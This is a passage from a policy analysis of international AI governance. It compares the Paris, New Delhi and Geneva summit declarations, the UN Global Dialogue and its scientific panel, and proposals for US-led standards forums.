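Britain was also promoting itself. Sunak wanted the country to lead the world in regulating AI, and at the end of the Seoul summit his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, praised the "Bletchley Effect" of a meeting she said she had "spearheaded". Velasco and colleagues see this ambition as useful, because a host whose reputation is at stake works hard to secure commitments. They also recommend choosing neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend. Securing commitments can conflict with broad participation, since a government that wants prestige has reason to prefer wording that everyone can sign to wording that would bind them.

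A host also gains more from announcing new promises than from checking old ones, particularly if an earlier host obtained them. The summits had no permanent staff to check them. Velasco and colleagues propose a small team that would serve several hosts in turn, with meetings between summits to review progress. In practice, METR, SaferAI (the group behind the framework scores) and other outsiders have done much of the checking, but they can compare only the documents that companies release and have no power to demand the rest.

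## The Paris, New Delhi and Geneva summits, where the agenda changes with the host

The companies that signed in Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. By then France controlled the agenda and had other priorities. No treaty or permanent secretariat ties a host to the previous host's plans. Velasco and colleagues call the series so far an improvised sequence. India changed the theme again in 2026, and Switzerland has chosen its own for 2027.

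### Paris widens the theme

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and extended it to investment, jobs, access and the environment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Safety had been the original subject. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a disappointed participant who had expected France to respect the work begun at Bletchley, but the official statement supports his account.

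That statement, which is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026, lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not record which companies had met the deadline and set no new task on severe risks. They looked forward to four other international meetings on AI but did not mention the next summit in their own series.

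The Paris summit did produce some projects. A group of founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects with data, computing power and money. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body with a permanent staff. According to Climate Action, the agency's head announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April. A host can therefore keep a project going after the summit by handing it to an existing organisation, but nobody did this for the promises on frontier safety.

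Participants came from more than 100 countries. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency allowed latecomers to sign, and Climate Action soon counted 61 countries. China and India signed. Six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

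### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it. It also wanted the text to address harder questions about national security, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reason in a letter five months later. Britain had tried to change the text, but Clark (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the two sides could not agree on every part, though Britain signed other summit agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Clark added that Britain had worked closely with the French team throughout, so the refusal does not show that it distrusted the host.

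The United States gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk, the United Nations or AI's effect on the environment. The final text left out only the first. It also called for attention to gender equality and linguistic diversity, which many people at the time guessed had put the Americans off.

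Comparison with the summits before and after Paris suggests that both the positions in the text and US policy caused the American refusal. In May 2024 the Biden administration signed the Seoul Declaration, although the hosts had made inclusivity one of the summit's themes. Nine months later, under President Trump, such language had apparently become an obstacle, through no action of France's. But the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026. That text does not mention existential risk, the United Nations, human rights or gender equality, and it treats the environment only as a matter of energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The administration was evidently willing to endorse a declaration with different wording, so France probably lost the American signature by keeping its own.

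This conclusion has two weak points. The three conditions come from a newspaper report that Washington did not officially confirm. A year had also passed, and the United States may have had reasons to please India that were unrelated to the text.

France had little room to compromise. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments had unanimously approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. To satisfy Vance, Macron would have had to reopen a text that his closest partners had already accepted. Unlike the 2015 climate agreement, the statement needed only signatures, so France could keep its wording and proceed without the United States.

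Britain's refusal is harder to explain. Downing Street denied following Washington. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also casts doubt on this explanation and discusses possible causes in British domestic politics. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

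Britain said it did not sign in Paris because the declaration's wording on global governance and security was too thin. That reason became less convincing in 2026, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less about global governance and only a few general words about security. The government may have lowered its standard, decided that a second refusal would achieve nothing, or found it easier to sign once the United States did. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

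### New Delhi turns to access

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on how more countries could use and benefit from AI. The summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and drew far more people than any earlier one. Millennium Post's *AI for All* reports that about 118 countries took part, and NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India* puts the number of participants at nearly 300,000.

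Indian officials had begun negotiating the declaration before most of these people arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU delegations received a revised draft on 10 February. The final version still came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune (2026). It began with 88 endorsements, and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, the United Kingdom and China endorsed it, as did both Russia and Ukraine and both Iran and Israel.

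Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers a separate set of promises by developers, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The developers promised to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of their models across languages and cultures. A labour ministry could use the data to plan training, and people who speak Tamil or Swahili would gain from better testing. But neither promise requires a company to set a risk threshold or hold back a model, so on those points the developers added nothing to what they had accepted in Seoul.

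Discussion of frontier safety continued on the sidelines of the summit, as it had in Paris. AI Safety Connect, a group that works to involve more countries in the subject, held a full day of panels and a closed workshop that week. Its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, said in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) that the group meets at every AI summit and at the UN General Assembly because talks on safety need "a faster tempo". It started in Paris and plans to go to Switzerland. This private group has kept to one subject while the official hosts have changed theirs, but it cannot commit a government to anything.

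### The New Delhi and Bletchley texts compared

Neither declaration is legally binding. The table compares what governments accepted in each.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | The most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. | It remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better. |
| Areas of particular concern | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | None |
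| Developers | Those building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. | "Industry-led voluntary measures" are important. |
| National policy | Each government will develop policies to deal with the risks. | Policy frameworks should enable innovation while promoting the public interest. |
| Shared research | Governments will build a common understanding of the risks and support a network for research on frontier safety. | Governments take note of a voluntary network that would speed up the use of AI in science. |
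| Shared tools | No specific project | Governments recognise a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for trusted AI. |
| Access and skills | Outside the list of joint tasks | Governments take note of a voluntary charter on access to AI and of guidance on retraining workers. |
| Next meeting | 2024 | No date; governments look forward to "continued cooperation". |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it does not mention that the summit series began because governments feared what frontier models could do.

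India's defenders can fairly answer that the summit had a different purpose, since a government whose citizens cannot afford computing power may care more about access to it than about models it will never build. But the declaration's wording on access is as weak as its wording on security. The signatories "take note" of six initiatives, as the Copenhagen conference did of its climate accord, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. No government promised money, chips or training places, so the declaration commits them to little even on the subjects India chose.

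### Did weaker wording win more signatures?

The signature counts support only part of the conclusion a reader might draw from these two texts, that India won wider agreement by accepting weaker content.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 28 | More than 100 | About 118 |
| States that endorsed the text | 28 | 58 on the Canadian list | 90 |
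| Of the 28 Bletchley countries | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the growth in endorsements came from inviting more countries. Britain invited 28 governments, and all of them signed. India had about four times as many to ask, and roughly three-quarters endorsed its text. Support within the original 28 fell slightly, because Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the New Delhi list. The softer text won over none of the 28, since they had all accepted the stronger one.

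Paris is another difficulty for the claim. France had already removed nearly everything on severe risks, but the United States and Britain still did not sign its statement, so saying less about frontier safety was not enough to secure agreement. The change from Paris to New Delhi fits the claim better, because the two summits drew similar numbers of countries and India left out several subjects that the US government was said to dislike. Five of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list endorsed the New Delhi text.

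The United States probably did require a weaker text, but the figures do not show that most other governments did. Australia, Brazil, China, Germany and Japan endorsed all three texts, and might have endorsed a firmer one in New Delhi if India had offered it. India chose a text that nearly everyone could accept, including the United States, which has the most important developers, so it did not find out how much more the others would have agreed to.

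### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit, calling Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. Bernard Maissen, head of the Federal Office of Communications, described Switzerland to NDTV as a bridge between the Global North and the Global South.

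The Swiss Federal Council settled the main points of the Geneva summit in August 2026 (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It accepts sponsors but has ruled that their money will not influence the strategic direction, the official agenda or the political results.

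It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to manage a scientific institution funded by many governments. Unlike CERN's members, who had already agreed on its purpose, the governments coming to Geneva have not agreed on what they want from AI policy.

The Swiss have left much of the summit's content open. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the framework should leave room for new developments, and invites governments, businesses, researchers and civil society to consultations in the months before the summit. The French climate presidency of 2015 began in much the same way. NDTV (2026) paraphrases the responsible Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, as wanting "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. He also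 wants a joint declaration that governments could develop further at the following summit (Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026)).

If each host started from the previous host's text, that would address the main weakness of rotating hosts. Switzerland has taken some steps towards this. It prepared its bid with India and plans to invite representatives of all the earlier host countries. But the August announcements do not include a permanent secretariat or a review of what developers promised in Seoul, and they leave open who will draft the declaration and who will see the drafts. The sponsorship rule covers money, which is only one kind of influence. For example, digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* describes the organisation as an official summit partner that will run a large side event and promote Switzerland as a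 leader in trustworthy AI.

The host is not neutral about outcomes either. Rösti has said he favours minimal regulation and wants companies to set most standards for trustworthy AI. According to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), his first aim for the summit is to make Switzerland more attractive to AI companies, ahead of progress in international cooperation. Other hosts have had similar motives, and Switzerland has less at stake than the United States or China. Still, a government that wants binding rules has reason to watch how the Swiss handle the text.

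Rösti would also prefer that ministers responsible for AI attend instead of presidents and prime ministers, because he thinks ministers will have more concrete discussions. He may be right, since ministers usually know the subject better and need less ceremony. But Velasco and colleagues say the early summits produced commitments partly because national leaders attended. A minister may need approval from their government before accepting an unexpected offer.

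Members of every parliamentary group in Switzerland have argued that their government should take a firmer position and not just be a good host, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. They want extreme risks at the centre of the talks and results that outsiders can verify. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, one of them, the Green MP Gerhard Andrey, says an independent Swiss institute could test AI models, much as the Swiss laboratory in Spiez analyses chemical and biological hazards. He also wants countries to negotiate rules for AI in Geneva, as they do in Basel for the world's largest banks.

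Andrey writes that the government hesitated at first but has now asked parliament to accept the MPs' motion. He is one of the motion's sponsors, so he has reason to present this as a victory. If the government adopts the motion's aims, Switzerland will become a convener with a stated goal while keeping its reputation for fair procedure. It would then have to persuade the United States to discuss extreme risks, which the Americans reportedly wanted kept out of the Paris statement. They might accept a test centre more readily than a declaration about catastrophe.

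The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit and take over whatever Geneva produces. As with the climate conference in Dubai, some participants may ask whether the host's commercial interests affect its handling of the talks. The country has frontier developers, and one of them, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. If the Swiss text called for a check on the Seoul commitments, the next host would have to start with its own developers.

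## The United Nations dialogue and science panel, and the limits of their mandates

The UN's earlier model for talks on a fast-moving technology is the Internet Governance Forum. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, many governments wanted to end the United States' oversight of domain names, the addresses people use to find websites, but the United States refused. As a compromise, the governments asked the UN secretary-general to convene a yearly forum. The *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) called it a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process" and gave it no oversight powers. The forum could make recommendations "where appropriate", but its meetings have not negotiated joint texts.

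Because the Internet Governance Forum had no power, governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could all attend without risking a decision against them. Attendance grew from well over a thousand people in Athens in 2006 to several thousand in Kyoto in 2023. But the lack of power also gave some of them little reason to come. In *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), a UN panel on digital cooperation identified the forum's shortcomings as too few outcomes that anyone could act on and limited participation by governments and businesses, especially from small and developing countries.

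The dispute that led to the forum's creation was settled outside it. The United States gave up its oversight of domain names in 2016, after talks organised by ICANN, the non-profit body that manages them. Years of discussion at the forum may have made this easier, but that is hard to show. The General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025 despite its limited results.

### What resolution 79/325 allows

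On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating two separate bodies for AI. Governments and others talk in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. The table is based on the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its last row refers to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

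| Stage | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, every year | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, with thematic briefs |
| First Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" | A discussion and a summary by the two co-chairs |
| Second Dialogue, New York, May 2027 | The same, plus separate consultations among governments | Another summary, and "common understandings on priority areas" |
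| Review of the Global Digital Compact, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027 | The General Assembly | A possible decision on whether the panel and the Dialogue continue |

The word "non-prescriptive" in the resolution limits the panel's freedom to recommend a policy, though the resolution does not explicitly forbid it. The panel can still compare options. For instance, it could report that compulsory testing would catch more dangerous models than voluntary testing, and by how much, without telling governments to require testing.

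The Assembly wants the Dialogue's discussions to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven listed subjects. On the scale of four degrees of taking a position, the Assembly has given the Dialogue a principle but no specific result to pursue. It also limited the Dialogue and the science panel to non-military AI, so neither has a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons, even if an army and a bank use the same model.

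The common understandings due in 2027 are the strongest of the listed outputs, but they are only an "input" to the later review. The resolution contains no voting rule for them and no procedure for checking what governments do afterwards.

### The first session, in Geneva

According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 of the 193 member states sent delegations to the session of 6–7 July 2026. That is many more than the roughly 118 countries at the New Delhi summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Other totals range from 2,200 to 4,200, perhaps because some include people who registered or followed online.

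Katie Strickland, the White House adviser sent by the United States, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues, while the European Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of the dialogue and the science panel, says technology companies have called on governments to act together on safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. He expects the frontier laboratories to become more involved. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted him two days before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the Security Council.

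The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had prepared the session through six months of consultations. As described earlier, governments put capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Over 500 of the roughly 1,500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to the press release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. This is a modest sign of trust in the convener. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that participants at a follow-up meeting were more critical and asked for greater openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use the input they receive.

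Governments also differed on whether to mention human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The article argues that access to AI technology is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

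### A summary instead of an agreement

On the first day, a reporter asked whether the session would end in a joint statement. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López instead described a co-chairs' summary and the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations list existing projects so that others can join them. She said people had asked for "more than simple speeches". Six months earlier, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had similarly called for an "action-orientated" process in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The hub may help a health ministry find a partner, but no one is asked to do anything new.

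The summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion, and no government has to accept it. In it they observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out in an abstract:

1. AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
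3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

The safety of frontier models is not one of the four areas, although one of the four thematic discussions was on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first. This is most likely because the co-chairs looked for points on which governments agreed, and governments had ranked something else first. The summary probably describes the governments' views fairly and the other participants' views less well.

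The treatment of human rights shows how much discretion people have when they write a summary. The co-chairs saw convergence where the article in EJIL: Talk! described a division. Both readings are defensible, because a government that leaves human rights out of a short speech has not rejected them, and every member state had accepted the subject in the resolution. Tammsaar had also told reporters that human rights were the "foundation for all of it", and a co-chair who holds that view has some reason to treat a government's silence on the subject as agreement.

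The fourth area concerns the convener itself. A UN forum can take no side on AI policy and still have an interest in its own survival. Its supporters will need this sentence when the General Assembly reviews the mandate.

### Why the scientists made no recommendations

The scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, wrote the report in about six weeks.

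At the press briefing, reporters repeatedly asked for recommendations. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera wanted to know why the panel had not given a view on whether an international body should examine new models before their release. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Bengio and Ressa gave three reasons for declining:

- **The mandate.** The panel's task is to establish facts, and deciding what to do belongs to the member states.
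- **The quality of the evidence.** Bengio distinguished what is true from what people want. When the two mix, he said, "the truth gets distorted", and he gave the political wrangling over summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example. People who had seen this happen advised the new panel to keep science and policy apart.
- **The audience.** Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy.

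These are good reasons for a body whose members must work together for three years. If the panel had proposed compulsory testing, a government that opposed such testing could have attacked the panel's evidence to defeat the proposal. Both co-chairs can also argue for policies elsewhere, and Bengio said that they do.

Amélie Bottollier-Depois of the news agency AFP raised the main objection, which was that the IPCC had described the science of climate change for decades and it had not worked. The problem is worse for AI because of what the panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to decide, but by the time it is conclusive they may no longer be able to act. Facts alone cannot resolve this dilemma. If experts think a model has a 5% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, whether to delay it depends on how much risk a society will accept, and the panel leaves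 that judgment to governments.

Bengio answered that the UN had given the political work to the Dialogue, and Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". It did not happen there, because the Dialogue could produce only a discussion and a summary. In July 2026 the panel left recommendations to a forum that could not adopt them. The gap could narrow in 2027, when governments try to agree on common understandings.

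In practice the panel does comment on policy. Ressa told reporters that developers set their own risk thresholds, without a standard evaluation or outside verification, and that coordination and independent measurement are lacking. It is easy to infer from this what she would like governments to build. She went further on human rights and democracy, calling a move from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them the "most urgent governance shift", which is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

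### A challenge to the panel's independence

If the panel's value lies in neutral evidence, readers need to know how it arrived at its findings. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), all from Umeå University in Sweden, argue that readers cannot tell. They say they have found no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that the report does not show how the panel guards against capture.

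Some of the critics' complaints concern funding and conflicts of interest. The report lists its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund derived from technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of interest by individual members. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The critics want them published, and they want a standing committee that can exclude members from work on subjects where they have a conflict.

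Other complaints concern the panel's methods. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on developers' figures for its own claims about what AI can do. Its report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining why. This emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. The report also presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point", so readers cannot see where the experts disagreed.

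Ressa had partly defended the consensus a week before the critique appeared. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This makes it unlikely that one faction exaggerated the danger. But it confirms that members bargained over the text, and a minimum that 40 people can accept hides their boldest and most sceptical views. The panel could publish minority opinions without recommending any policy, so its mandate allows what the critics ask for here.

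Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's independence from states. They ask whether governments filter its reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. The resolution contains no such approval step. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments argued over their influence on the panel when they negotiated the resolution. Developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any such influence.

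A stronger point is that the panel's secretariat is inside the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two. One of them, Dignum, served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are not complete outsiders. Tech Policy Press, which published them, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, so it is unlikely to publish an attack on Omidyar's funding.

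### A Secretary-General with positions of his own

António Guterres treated the panel and the Dialogue differently. He introduced the panel's report to the press, told governments "do not wait", and left before the questions out of "full respect for the panel's independence". Five days later, he opened the Dialogue with a political speech.

The UN Secretary-General said society was the subject of an experiment "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He asked for renewable power for data centres and for every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land its systems use (UN Geneva, *AI Governance*, 2026). He also proposed a pledge on child safety and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate. The next day, Rebecca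 Finlay, who co-chaired one of the discussions, recalled that he had also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them (United Nations transcript).

An outspoken secretary-general does less damage to a forum's neutrality if he controls neither its agenda nor the drafting of its text. The resolution gives both tasks to the co-chairs, whom the president of the General Assembly appoints. Their summary is some evidence that they acted independently of Guterres. Its four areas of convergence include protecting children and building capacity, which he favoured, but leave out renewable power, weapons and baselines for frontier systems, which he also raised. Many governments wanted the first two as well, so their inclusion does not show that he influenced the text.

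The resolution makes the Secretary-General responsible for arranging staff support for both bodies, but he has more influence over the panel than over the dialogue. He recommended the panel's 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. A government that distrusts his views on AI could therefore have more reason to suspect bias in the panel's membership than in the co-chairs' summary.

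The secretary-general's speech probably did not cause the American delegation's low rank, since Washington had to choose its delegate before he spoke. Washington may have expected such a speech, but Oweke describes a broader scepticism in the United States about the UN's role in AI, which a less outspoken secretary-general would not have removed.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters in Geneva that "inaction also means taking a side". She was speaking about social media companies that let disinformation spread, and she based her argument on treaties that governments had already signed, such as the Genocide Convention. The argument is less convincing for frontier AI, because no comparable treaty establishes which side a convener should take. She also said that a group of willing states need not wait for all 193 UN members to agree.

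### Chief executives beside heads of state

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had more success in attracting companies. On 2 July it launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, together with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed.

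The commission's goal is to expand access to AI and narrow the divide facing the 2.2 billion people still offline. It has no regulatory task. Senior executives may have joined because wider access also means more customers for chips and software, and membership places no limits on their companies' models. The contrast with the Dialogue suggests that a stated goal does not deter developers if it suits their business.

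But the ITU achieved this by choosing the commission's members, and it left out civil society and academic researchers. In an open letter to the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, signatories objected that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". One of them, the child-safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, argues that local organisations are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that the ITU modelled the commission on its 2010 Broadband Commission, whose record shows the limits of voluntary initiatives.

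### The session in New York and the end of the mandate

The Dialogue meets next on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, which co-organised the Seoul summit. Their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's because the resolution requires them to seek agreement among governments as well as summarise a discussion.

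Only governments will take part in those consultations, though the co-chairs must take other contributions into account. This fits Natorski's argument that states keep the decisive role in AI forums that also include companies and campaigners. The governments ranked capacity-building first, and the groups that ranked safety first will not take part. A text on access and skills therefore looks easier to agree on than one on frontier models, unless a few governments make safety a condition of their support.

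Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings forum doubted the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. One thought its most plausible role was to coordinate the work of other bodies. Stokel-Walker reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

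Any change to the mandate will probably have to wait for the review of the Global Digital Compact in late 2027 or 2028, although member states can propose a separate resolution at any time. The General Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year, but it scheduled only two sessions and left the decision on whether it should continue to that review. The panel's members were appointed in February 2026 for three years, so they could still be writing reports in 2028 with no Dialogue to present them to.

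## Forums led by the United States or China

In June 2026, less than three weeks before the UN's first Dialogue, American developers discussed a forum led by Washington. In July, nine days after the Dialogue closed, China founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Both countries can offer participants more than Switzerland or the UN can, because they have money, chips and leading models. But they compete with each other in AI, so participants have to consider whether the rules will favour the host's companies.

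### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders who had lunch with AI executives on 17 June had just seen how easily they could lose access to American models. The week before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls after researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to disable both models worldwide. The South African news site TechCentral reported that Anthropic did not restore access until two weeks later, after negotiations that followed no rules or protocol.

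Semafor reports that the leaders and executives at the lunch discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said afterwards that countries and businesses were "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries". He hoped its standards would help to secure continued access to frontier models. Another OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it for seven years.

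Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had suggested the idea and sells its models abroad. Tanner and colleagues say the summit's AI talks centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, and mention no decision to create a forum. Carney's comparison also fits badly with Lehane's description, because China belongs to the G20 and the Financial Stability Board. A forum on that model would include China, while a club of democracies would not.

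### What the developers asked Washington to lead

Altman developed the idea in the *Financial Times* in July. According to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”*, he wants an international forum, led by the United States, that sets safety standards and publishes impartial analysis of what AI can do. It would then make the technology available to the countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. The forum would include government representatives and independent experts. It would supervise the laboratories to keep commercial pressure from driving them into an unsafe race. Without such a forum, Altman expects governments to restrict AI country by country.

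Later that month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the United States. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight and lives on the industry's money. His plan has two stages:

1. Laboratories voluntarily share each frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.
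2. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

The rules would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the rest. Hassabis expects laboratories to volunteer for testing partly for prestige, because being tested would mark a company as important. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions".

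On 21 September, OpenAI made a more modest call than Altman's in July. It asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards that each government could choose whether to adopt. The standards would cover, for example, how much of a company's research is done by AI systems on their own and when a human must step in. They "would not be licenses" or compulsory reviews, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the network of testing institutes.

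| Proposal | Convener | Who pays | Position built in | Place for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum discussed at Évian | Possibly the United States | No funder named in Semafor's account | Standards should keep frontier models available | Outside, if only democracies can join |
| Altman's forum, July | The United States | No funder named in ECO's account | Countries that follow the rules should get the models | Not excluded by name, but under American leadership |
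| Hassabis's standards body, July | A private body with Washington's backing | The AI laboratories | Testing should come before release, and later become compulsory | Same tests for Chinese models, with no means of compelling their developers |
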